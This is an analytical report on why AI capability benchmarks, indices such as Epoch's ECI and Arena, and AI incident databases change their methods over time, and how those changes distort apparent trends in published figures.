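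Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate of version 1 at 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4. Even a flawless mathematician could therefore have expected only about 57% and 60%. When Epoch uses the old scores in its capability index, it stretches them so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%:

rescaled score = version 1 score / (1 − error rate)

In April 2026 Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reported version 1 scores for GPT-5.5 Pro of 52% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% on Tier 4, though it could not confirm whether Epoch or OpenAI had run the tests. Rescaled, these scores become 91% and 67%. Readers of the original report would have thought Tiers 1 to 3 were about half solved, but because of the errors in version 1, the model was probably close to the highest score it could get.

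According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4 of version 2, and GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. GPT-5.5 is generally a little weaker than GPT-5.5 Pro, yet its score on the corrected Tier 4 is nearly double the Pro model's score on the old one, so most of the difference must come from the correction. The rescaled 67% is fairly close to the new result, since Tier 4 has only 41 private problems and the standard error is about 7 points.

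Rescaling is still approximate. It assumes that a model scores zero on the faulty problems and that these problems are as hard as the others. If a model sometimes matched the answer key on a faulty problem, its rescaled score would be too high.

The Decoder illustrates Anthropic's progress by noting that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026. Epoch had not yet released version 2, so this compares a score on the old version with one on the new version. Rescaling raises the 10% limit to about 17%. The improvement to 88% is still very large, but it is roughly fivefold rather than the ninefold implied by the published scores.

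Version 1 had also changed several times before Epoch replaced it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens in November 2025 because more and more of them were running out. It then reran only a selection of recent, strong models. In January 2026 it fixed two Tier 4 problems, each worth 2.1 percentage points. Epoch could regrade the stored answers to one, because the fault was in the grading program, but had to rerun models on the other. It reran only those that had scored over 10%, so weaker models that might have solved the problem were not retested. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right, so the repairs alone could have added about 4 points to its score.

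### Audits and live websites

FrontierMath is unusual mainly because its makers checked it so thoroughly. In October 2026 Epoch started Benchmark Reviews, a program that audits other organizations' tests as well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that in a later batch one benchmark was graded "Verified", three were graded "Flawed", and four did not provide enough information for a verdict. The batch is too small to estimate how common serious flaws are.

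Much older tests still contain errors too. Developers have quoted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, since 2020. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They found the answer key wrong in 63 of 69 disputed cases, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). In 61 cases the answer the models shared was correct.

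Those 63 questions are only 1.2% of the total, which would hardly have mattered when models scored 50%. For a model that scores 93%, they could account for a sixth of its apparent mistakes. The true number of wrong keys may be higher, because this kind of comparison can miss errors that the models share with the key.

Auditors increasingly use models' answers to decide which benchmark questions to check. A method from the Stanford AI Lab searches for questions with odd patterns of right and wrong answers, such as one that strong models miss and weak models get right. A language model screens these questions before human experts review them. Across nine well-known benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions that the method ranked as most suspicious were flawed. Correcting a benchmark this way takes less work, so benchmark makers may well rescore their tests more often.

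Some tests change even when nobody edits them. OSWorld measures how well a model can operate a computer, and some of its tasks involve live websites. A shop may redesign its pages, remove a product or start blocking automated visitors, which makes the task harder or impossible even though its wording and version number stay the same. If a tenth of the tasks depended on such sites and half of those tasks became impossible, the highest possible score would fall by 5 percentage points.

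Retesting a stored model would not separate drift from progress here, because the old test no longer exists. If an old model scores 40% one year and 36% the next, the difference reflects changes to the websites, plus noise, but nobody can run a newer model on last year's sites. Saved copies of the pages would preserve the old test, but it would become less like ordinary computer use as the real sites changed.

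### Why an anchored index still moves

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fixes the scores of two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI introduced the index with nearly 40 benchmarks. By September 2026 it had 59, counting the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately.

The calculation first gives each model a raw capability C, on a scale with no natural unit. Epoch then converts it:

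ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Suppose the raw values are 2 for Sonnet, 4 for GPT-5 and 5 for a newer model, which gives the newer model an ECI of 160. Epoch then adds benchmarks on which GPT-5 does worse than expected, and its raw value falls to 3.8. Sonnet stays at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by definition. The newer model's raw value has not changed, but its ECI rises to 130 + 20 × 3 / 1.8 = 163.3. A model with a raw value of 0 drops from 110 to 107.8. The scale has stretched by 11%, so a trend of 14 points a year would become one of 15.6.

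Anchors therefore stop the scale from sliding, but any new evidence about an anchor model shows up as a change in all the others. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed. Three models show how large the shifts can be. The earlier values come from Epoch AI and Tech Jack Solutions, and the later ones from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026:

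| Model | Earlier ECI | ECI in September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 138.81 (high reasoning effort) | 141.11 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 141.96 (medium reasoning effort) | 145.91 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 (April 2026) | 161.71 | +2.7 |

At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, GPT-5.5 Pro's rise equals about ten weeks of progress. A lower raw value for GPT-5 would raise all three models' scores, increasing each one's distance from 130 by the same percentage. But GPT-5 nano's distance grew by 26% and GPT-5.5 Pro's by 9%, so other estimates must have changed too.

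The figures for GPT-5 mini also reflect a difference in what Epoch counts. The earlier table had a separate score for each level of reasoning effort. The September index has one score per model and uses its best result on each benchmark, whatever the setting. This rule makes sense for measuring a model's peak performance, but it favors frequently tested models. If five settings were equally good and each result had an independent standard error of 3 points, the best of the five would be about 3.5 points too high on average.

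Test conditions can affect scores enough to be a concern. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which one model scored anywhere from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, depending on how the test was run. Technical failures can also lower a score. When Epoch first tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, it marked 21 of 290 problems as wrong because the developer's servers kept returning errors. A later rerun had no such trouble.

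Changes in the methodology of component benchmarks can also change the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR's time horizons are among the index's 59 component benchmarks, so a change in METR's tasks or formula can change a model's ECI. Some other inputs are scores that developers reported for their own models, and Epoch acknowledges that developers may have published only the favorable ones.

### Points per year

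In its September analysis, Epoch fitted one trend to the leading models released before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to the leading reasoning models since September 2024. The index rose by 6 points a year on the first trend and 14 on the second. These rates are not strictly comparable with those in Epoch's two earlier analyses of this question, because the earlier analyses extended the index to models from before 2023 and this one did not.

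The two anchor models, whose scores are fixed, determine part of the slope. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 about 13.5 months later, in August 2025. The line between them rises by 17.7 points a year however much Epoch revises its data, so revisions can change only other models' scores. Stretching the scale uniformly would not change the ratio between the two trends, so the finding that progress more than doubled in speed is more robust than either rate alone.

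Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174 in November 2026. The September trend line had predicted about 168 for that date. The 6-point difference equals five months of progress, but the two numbers come from different versions of the index because Epoch had changed the statistical method a week before the announcement.

### The Bayesian fit

The old ECI method chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, given the data and some starting assumptions. Emilia Álvarez and Barry (2026) present the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

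The change also affects how much each result counts. The new method expects less random variation near the ends of a benchmark's scale:

standard deviation = 2σ × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level at an expected score of 50%. If σ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points when μ is 50% and 2.8 points when μ is 98%. A score 5 points below expectation is half a standard deviation low in the first case and 1.8 standard deviations low in the second. The old method treated these two misses alike, but under the new one, a strong model's lower-than-expected score on an easy test can reduce its ECI more than it did before.

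The beta distribution that Epoch AI uses does not allow a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. The choice of 99.9% is somewhat arbitrary, and Tim H (2026) objected to it in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* within two weeks of the change.

The ECI formula shows why the cutoff could matter. A model would need a capability of 167 for an expected score of 99% on ARC-AGI, 178 for 99.9%, and 189 for 99.99%. Its other results will normally keep its ECI from moving nearly that much. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, whereas in September any four scores were enough. The stricter rule may also exclude some models that qualified before.

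Epoch still uses the old method in its separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, both take the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the Bayesian fit, then estimate the models' capabilities with the earlier squared-error method. A third index, for cybersecurity, starts from a separate fit with 34 extra benchmarks and may lag behind updates to the main one. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better on mathematics than on other subjects. But Epoch scales all three indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't measure whether mathematics is advancing faster than software engineering.

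### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of a model's scores on a set of benchmarks. When some of the tests become too easy for models, the company replaces them and issues a new version. It doesn't use anchor models to keep scores comparable between versions, so a harder set of tests lowers every score. Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 on version 3 and 48 on version 4, which came out in January 2026.

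Few people would mistake a 25-point drop for a real decline. A chart that joins an old model's version 3 score to a new model's version 4 score is more dangerous, because the drop could cancel out a year or more of improvement. The ECI avoids such obvious breaks, but its smaller revisions are easier to overlook.

Version 5 was out by late October 2026, when Lambert (2026) argued in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more about raising scores than about creating meaningful tests at the frontier. If so, there will be more versions, and each will need its own starting point.

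### Arena's ranking rules

Epoch leaves Arena-style ratings out of the ECI because they do not lie between 0 and 100%. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, estimates each model's strength from visitors' votes and converts it into points, with a 400-point gap meaning a tenfold difference in strength. A change in that calculation can reorder the leaderboard even with no new votes.

The most important such change concerned style. Visitors tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists, so a developer can gain points through formatting. In August 2024 Arena's operators added a correction to their formula:

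chance that A beats B = σ(a − b + γ × difference in style)

Here a and b are the logarithms of the two models' strengths, and γ measures how much style affects votes. The operators used the votes to estimate a separate γ for answer length and for each of three kinds of formatting. Length mattered most, with a γ of about 0.25. Between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is longer by one standard deviation would win 56% of the time, the same effect as a lead of about 43 points. After the correction for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The operators first offered the corrected ranking as an option and made it the default in 2025.

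The original ranking is the better guide to which answers visitors liked, and the corrected one is probably closer to which answers had better content. But a clear layout helps readers, and a longer answer may contain more information. The correction removes the average benefit of length, including any part due to that information. Since the operators keep the votes, they can calculate both rankings for any past date, which the Census Bureau cannot do with its two survey questions.

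A more serious dispute followed in April 2025, when Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favored a few large companies. Developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The critics also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena's voting data, which could help them train models that Arena's voters would prefer.

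The advantage from private testing is partly due to luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. If 27 equally good versions each got that many votes, the highest rating would be about 13 points too high on average. Votes cast after release would gradually correct this error. They would not remove the advantage if Arena's visitors preferred one version, because its higher rating would accurately reflect their preference, even if it were no better at anything else.

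Arena's operators disputed several of the critique's figures. They also replied that submitting more models is not unfair to other developers, and invited all developers to submit more. That is a reasonable defense of the ranking as an open contest. It is a weaker defense of using Arena's history to measure progress, because a company that goes from testing one version to testing 27 will tend to gain points even if its models have not improved.

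### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran its Open LLM Leaderboard on its own computers to give every model the same tests under the same conditions. The scores still depended on the grading program. In 2023 the company compared three programs for MMLU, and LLaMA-65B scored about 64% with two of them and 49% with the third. The questions were the same, but one program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D, while another compared the probabilities of the full answers.

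In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six of the leaderboard's benchmarks, because models had come close to human scores on some and showed signs of contamination on others. Version 2 used harder tests, including GPQA and a more difficult edition of MMLU. It also changed the arithmetic. Version 1 had averaged the raw scores, so a model that guessed at random got about 25% on MMLU and 50% on WinoGrande, which offers two choices. Version 2 subtracts the score expected from guessing:

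adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) / (100% − guessing score)

Adjusting for guessing turns a raw score of 40% on a four-choice test into 20%. The ECI uses the same adjustment. Because the tests and the arithmetic changed together, the fall in a model's average from version 1 to version 2 does not show how much harder the new questions were. Anyone with the raw scores can undo the adjustment, but measuring the effect of the new questions requires scores from models tested on both sets.

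## Changes in what gets counted: AI incident databases

Nobody knows how many harmful events involving AI happen in a year, whereas a benchmark has a known number of questions. An incident count depends on how many of these events happen, but also on how many become public, reach a database and meet its criteria for inclusion.

### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database. Before opening a new incident, an editor applies the five-question test described by Atherton and McGregor: whether there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, a harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. Many embarrassing failures don't pass. Editors normally leave out a chatbot outage, even if thousands of users report it, and a wrong answer that nobody relied on. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts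 as a near harm, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't.

The OECD monitor does not yet take submissions. It uses language models to sort news events. A small model first discards those that look unrelated, and a larger one classifies the rest. The models then classify each event's articles individually, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. Another model then compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them.

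Like the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC takes submissions from anyone, but its scope is wider. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) describes it as covering "incidents and controversies" relating to AI. One entry from 2024 concerns the controversy over the material Adobe used to train its image generator Firefly. The AI Incident Database would probably exclude it, because collecting data to train an AI system does not count as harm caused by the system.

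### Changed definitions and software

In November 2024 the OECD changed its software and began applying a new definition of incidents and hazards. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the old method, under which an incident or hazard was an "unexpected or unintended event" that led to harm, potential harm or "deviations from expected performance". A harmless malfunction could have counted under that definition, but under the new one it counts only if it could plausibly have led to harm. The new definition also covers any "use" of AI that leads to harm, so it clearly includes deepfake fraud, which the fraudster both expects and intends. The change may therefore have raised the count for some kinds of event and lowered it for others.

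The old software was a classifier trained on 1,762 examples. In tests, 89% of the cases it flagged were real incidents, and it found 90% of the real ones. But 72% of the test examples were real incidents, which are much rarer in the news. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 AI-related events are real incidents, and the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It would record 9 real incidents and about 10 false ones, so more than half of its entries would be wrong. The OECD's description of the new method gives no comparable error rates.

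The OECD is reclassifying its older entries with the new method to make the series consistent. This should remove false entries from the early years, but it won't add events that the old classifier missed unless the OECD also goes back to the original news archive. Otherwise, the counts for the early years may end up too low compared with recent ones, which would make growth look too fast.

Language coverage may have changed as well. The old classifier worked on English articles, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the current system as multilingual. (HAI is the Stanford institute that publishes the AI Index.)

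The AI Incident Database has changed more gradually. Its operators say they accept or reject reports under "a growing rule set". In 2022 it introduced a separate category of "issues", for harms that have not yet happened or that nobody has yet detected. Atherton and McGregor's guide, which took effect on 1 October 2026, lets editors keep a record of a whole campaign alongside records of single events within it. A deepfake investment scam that runs in several countries might be one incident, but editors could now record a second if the scam's use in one country had a well-documented victim and a police response. Under the guide, editors should not split events merely to multiply records. The guide also incorporates practices that editors had already developed, so any effect on the count may have begun before October.

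Counts can fall too. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify or remove the incident.

### How a count can double without more incidents

The path from event to entry can be written as a product:

recorded count = true incidents × share reported × share found × share admitted

"Reported" means that someone described the event publicly, "found" that a submitter or program brought it to the database, and "admitted" that it passed the inclusion rules. In this invented example, the number of true incidents stays the same:

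| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share reported | 40% | 50% |
| Share of those found | 50% | 64% |
| Share of those admitted | 50% | 62.5% |
| Recorded count | 100 | 200 |

Newspapers might have hired more technology reporters, the database might have added a language, and its editors might have relaxed a rule. Each change would raise the share it affects by only about a quarter and would attract little attention, but together they would roughly double the count.

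Staffing can also affect the count. According to CSET, incident databases rely mainly on reports from citizens, volunteers to enter data, and irregular donations. If 50 qualifying incidents are reported every month but volunteers have time to enter only 30, the monthly count will rise when the database finds more volunteers, even if nothing else changes.

The true number of incidents depends on both how much people use AI and how often that use causes harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) calls the amount of use "exposure" and argues that analysts should estimate it separately. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether incidents rose because AI became more dangerous or because people used it more.

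### Late additions to past years

Editors of the AI Incident Database date an incident by when the harm happened, if they can establish it. An article that reaches them in 2026 about an event in 2024 therefore adds to the count for 2024. The database's *Apps and Summaries* page has a chart of the gap between each incident and its first published report. Incidents take longer than that to enter the database, because someone also has to submit the report and an editor has to accept it.

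Successive editions of the AI Index show these late additions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023, a rise of 32.3%. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) reported 233 for 2024, a rise of 56.4%. That rise implies 149 incidents for 2023, which is 26 (21%) more than the previous edition reported.

| Edition | Latest year | Count for that year | Count for the year before | Growth |
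|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | 123 | 93 (implied) | 32% |
| 2025 | 2024 | 233 | 149 (implied) | 56% |
| 2026 | 2025 | 362 | 233 | 55% |

Taking the 2023 count from the 2024 edition and the 2024 count from the 2025 edition gives growth of 89% (233 / 123 = 1.89) instead of 56%. The 89% may be closer to the truth, even though mixing editions usually causes errors, because the two counts are about the same age. The 2025 edition compares a 2023 count that had an extra year of additions with a 2024 count that was still new. If the 2024 count also grew by 21% over the following year, as the 2023 count did, it would reach 282, which is 89% above 149.

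By 2 July 2025 the count for 2024 had risen to 265, about two-thirds of the way from 233 to 282, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025). The 89% figure assumes that editors work equally fast each year. If they cleared their backlog sooner in early 2025 than in early 2024, the first count for 2024 would have been more complete, and 89% would be too high.

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reported 362 incidents for 2025, "up from 233 in 2024". According to a footnote, figures for past years are continually updated, but 233 is the same number as in the previous edition. Using the July 2025 count of 265 for 2024 would reduce the growth from 55% to 37%. Stanford HAI seems to have combined a new count for 2025 with an old one for 2024, and so accidentally compared counts taken about equally long after the years they cover. Both growth rates are defensible, but they measure different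 things, and a reader can't tell from the headline which one it gives.

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the count for the ten months to October 2025 had passed the total for 2024. This is stronger evidence of growth in recorded incidents, because the 2025 count was less complete than the 2024 count and late additions would only have widened the gap.

Late additions can also create a false decline at the end of a series. On 16 January 2024 the software company Surfshark downloaded the incidents for 2023 and found 54 in the first quarter, 33 in the second, 14 in the third and 22 in the fourth. Surfshark's *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* suggested that companies were starting to prevent such incidents. But the count for 2023 later rose by 26. If all 26 happened in the second half of the year, that half's total would rise from 36 to 62, compared with 87 in the first half. Late additions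 could account for at most about half of the apparent drop.

Leaving out the latest year is safer. According to its note, an earlier dataset of AIAAIC's incidents, hosted on the data site Baselight, omits those reported in 2022 because submissions go through lengthy vetting.

The AI Index has also changed databases. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) used AIAAIC and reported a 26-fold increase since 2012. The next edition used the AI Incident Database and reported a more than twentyfold increase since 2013. These figures do not form one series because the databases have different rules. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) still has AIAAIC's term "controversies" in its title, although its 2026 data file comes from the AI Incident Database.

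### Different counts for the same period

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* reports that on 5 May 2024 AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657. The OECD monitor counts far more incidents than either. It averaged 326 a month in the half-year to January 2026, while the AI Incident Database's total for 2025 was 362, or about 30 a month.

This elevenfold gap comes partly from events that human editors never see, especially those outside the English-language press, and partly from duplicates. The OECD's software gathers articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. A death, a lawsuit six months later and a settlement the following year could become three OECD entries but would be one incident in the AI Incident Database.

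Mengesha and colleagues, who include the AI Incident Database's co-editor Sean McGregor, measured the effect for one kind of harm. They looked for cases in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They first searched both databases with the help of a language model, then checked the matches by hand. They also estimated the number of such conversations from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use:

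| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6× |
| Individual cases among them | 1 | 3 | 3× |
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6× |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 | 3× |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7× |
| Estimated harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56× |

The researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem from the 77 entries, which left three cases. In the AI Incident Database, the other six matches for 2025 were three safety tests and three general stories. A reader could conclude from this table either that the harm grew almost tenfold or that chatbots became safer.

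The last two rows are the least certain. The researchers assumed that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT's and that those chatbots respond like OpenAI's models. The harmful shares come from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, so they probably overstate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The direction of the change is more credible than the level, but the researchers' simulation gave only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation fell.

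### What a rising count supports

Incident counts may track press attention, which would make them a poor measure of danger. Reuel attributes the increase in 2024 to wider use of AI and greater public awareness, which may lead people to report incidents more often. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database's statistics as "heavily impacted by sampling bias".

Stanford HAI points out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both show a sharp increase in reported incidents. This is weaker evidence of a real increase than two independent counts would be, because both depend heavily on the news. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI accidents, both counts would rise even if the number of accidents stayed the same.

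Evidence that doesn't depend on journalists is more mixed. In a survey by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organizations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. A company's definition of an incident may differ from a database's, and many public harms, such as deepfake scams by criminals, would never appear in a survey of organizations.

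The databases are most useful for showing which kinds of harm have appeared. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish that people use voice cloning for fraud, however many go unreported. The National found that deepfakes made up almost a third of the incidents recorded each year since the start of 2023. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. A general increase in press attention would raise all categories by the same percentage, so it can't explain this shift in their shares. Journalists may find deepfakes especially interesting, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, since the tools have also become much easier to use.

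A category's share of incidents can fall while its count rises. In the MIT tracker, incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness have made up a smaller share each year since 2021. If the total rose from 100 to 360 while their share fell from 50% to 25%, the number of such incidents would rise from 50 to 90.

The databases are much weaker evidence that a harm is rare. The MIT AI Risk Repository counts no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. A lost job or a slow decline in wages has no obvious date and often can't be traced to a particular AI system, so it would be unlikely to pass the five-question test. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat an absence of records as an absence of incidents, and not to present counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure.

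Mengesha and colleagues use the number of recorded cases as a lower limit on the true harm. That is reasonable for well-established cases, but the AI Incident Database records allegations, some of which may be wrong. General stories can also inflate the limit. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm the matching entries described, and the total rose from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, almost entirely because of two general stories.

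### Mandatory reporting

A legal duty to report would reduce the dependence on journalists. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's frontier AI law and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply only to a handful of developers and to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific reporting as of May 2026.

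These laws may add little to public statistics at first. The EU's authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports they receive, and the American laws do not require public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues therefore expect no significant increase in public incident data.

If authorities did publish the reports, the database counts would have a large break in series. Suppose high-risk systems cause 1,000 serious incidents a year. The press reports 5% of them, a database finds 60% of those, and its editors accept 80% of what it finds, which leaves 24. Then a reporting duty takes effect, companies report 60% of the incidents, and the authorities publish every report. If the database still accepts 80%, its count rises twentyfold, to 480, although AI has become no more dangerous. Europe would also appear to have far more incidents than regions without such a duty.

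The new official count would cover some harms much better than the press does and leave out others. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. The mix would shift further if governments began with AI security incidents, as McGregor (2026) suggests in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, and security problems could then appear to surge.

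The OECD also plans to add court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and public submissions to its monitor. Editors of the AI Incident Database already prefer official documents, such as a regulator's notice, as the main source for a new record.

The databases could preserve their old series by labeling each incident with the kind of source that first reported it and continuing to publish a count based on news reports alone. The AI Incident Database stores every source with its publication date, so researchers could probably reconstruct such a count later. They would have to exclude incidents that the press covered only because a regulator had published a notice, since a reporting duty would increase the number of those too.

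## How often series change or close

Changes are common in all four families of AI statistics, although one as large as a legal duty to report incidents would be unusual. In a sample of 12 prominent series, the series changed about once every two years on average, and the median time from launch to first change was 12 months.

### A count of 12 series

A change counts here if it could alter published values and at least the year it happened is known. New models, newly reported incidents and fixes to a single model's score do not count, and several changes made together count as one. "Test" means that the makers changed the test items, the scoring or the testing conditions.

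Most of the dates come from records kept by the makers of each series. METR keeps an update log, for example, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the new statistical method of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to 4 November 2026.

| Series and starting date | Change | Kind | Old values public? | Overlap published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model database, June 2024 | May 2025 | Redefinition | Unclear | No |
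| Epoch AI's estimates of chip users, September 2026 | None | – | – | – |
| METR's time horizons, March 2025 | January 2026 | Test | Yes | Yes |
| | March 2026 | Revision | Unclear | Size of effect only |
| | November 2026 | Test | Unclear | Unclear |
| FrontierMath, February 2025 | November 2025 | Test | Unclear | Unclear |
| | January 2026 | Test | Unclear | Unclear |
| | June 2026 | Test | Yes | Unclear |
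| ECI, October 2025 | November 2026 | Test | In part | Unclear |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, May 2023 | June 2024 | Test | Yes | Yes |
| | February 2025 | Test | In part | Yes |
| | March 2025 | Closure | Yes | – |
| OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified scores, August 2024 | February 2026 | Closure | Yes | – |
| AI Incident Database, November 2020 | 2022 | Coverage | Yes | No |
| | October 2026 | Coverage | Yes | No |
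| OECD incident monitor, November 2023 | November 2024 | Redefinition | Unclear | No |
| AI Index's incident count, 2023 edition | 2024 edition | Coverage | Yes | No |
| BTOS question on AI use, September 2023 | November 2025 | Redefinition | Yes | No |
| Annual Business Survey questions on AI, 2018 | 2019 | Redefinition | Yes | No |

(FrontierMath is a little older than the table suggests, but the problem set behind Epoch's published results dates from 28 February 2025.)

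The observation period for each series runs to early December 2026 or to its closure, except that the Annual Business Survey's ends with its 2023 round. Together the 12 periods add up to about 32 years. Leaving out the two closures, which altered no values, gives:

16 changes / 32 years = 0.5 changes per series per year

The five series that test AI models changed nine times in about 8 years of observation, or 1.1 times a year, compared with 0.3 times a year for the other seven. One would expect this if series change mainly because models improve, since models outgrow a test much faster than firms outgrow a survey question.

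The 12-month median covers the 11 series that have lasted at least a year. The AI Index and the Annual Business Survey appear only once a year, so they could not have changed sooner than they did. All five series observed for at least three years had changed by the end of the third year. The method behind any of these numbers is therefore likely to change over several years.

Only three of the 16 changes came with a clearly documented overlap. They were METR's new tasks in January 2026 and two changes to the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose operator, Hugging Face, could rerun or regrade the models itself.

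### Why the count is rough

The sample consists of well-known series rather than a random selection. Several are well known partly because their methods changed, which probably makes the rate too high. But the sample leaves out Arena and Artificial Analysis's index, which have also changed their scoring or their tests.

The recorded rate of change is also higher for makers who document their changes. METR and FrontierMath, which both have unusually detailed public records, account for six of the 16 changes. A benchmark whose owner replaced a few questions every month without disclosing it would have a recorded rate of zero.

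METR's log is good but incomplete. Of its 17 entries between March 2025 and May 2026, 15 add models, one announces the web page and one reports the March 2026 correction. It has no entry for the January 2026 move to the new task suite, which changed the results more than the correction did, although the same page describes both versions of the suite.

The count excludes changes with no clear date, such as the ECI's switch to one score per model and Epoch's change of cutoff for "frontier" models.

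Users sometimes notice a change before the operator announces it. In *About GSM8K Scores*, Weyaxi asked Hugging Face why some models' results on a set of school mathematics problems were rising sharply. A staff member replied that a bug had affected about 150 models and that the team was rerunning them. The leaderboard was still on its first version, so its first change came before June 2024. Using the earlier date would leave the median at 12 months.

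No systematic study seems to have measured how often the methods behind AI statistics change. The closest is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, in which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) study how benchmarks become less useful over time. They treat each benchmark's properties as fixed, and acknowledge that this misses revised splits, refreshed questions and updated rules.

### How long benchmarks stay useful

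Epoch AI says, as background to its capability index, that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, but it gives no count. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of 60 text-based benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

Their measure compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance alone might produce:

saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

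If the five models have identical scores, R is zero and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls toward zero. A benchmark counts as highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or above.

The standard error depends on the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues replaced that number with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate. A test with 500 questions therefore counts as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 90% on this test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.96, which is very high saturation. With all 500 questions in the formula, the index would be 0.36, which is moderate.

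The total of 29 depends heavily on one technical choice. Akhtar and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into five categories, but only 18% stayed in the same category when the researchers repeated the analysis with the full number of questions. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean no change). The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more worn out than others than of how many are worn out.

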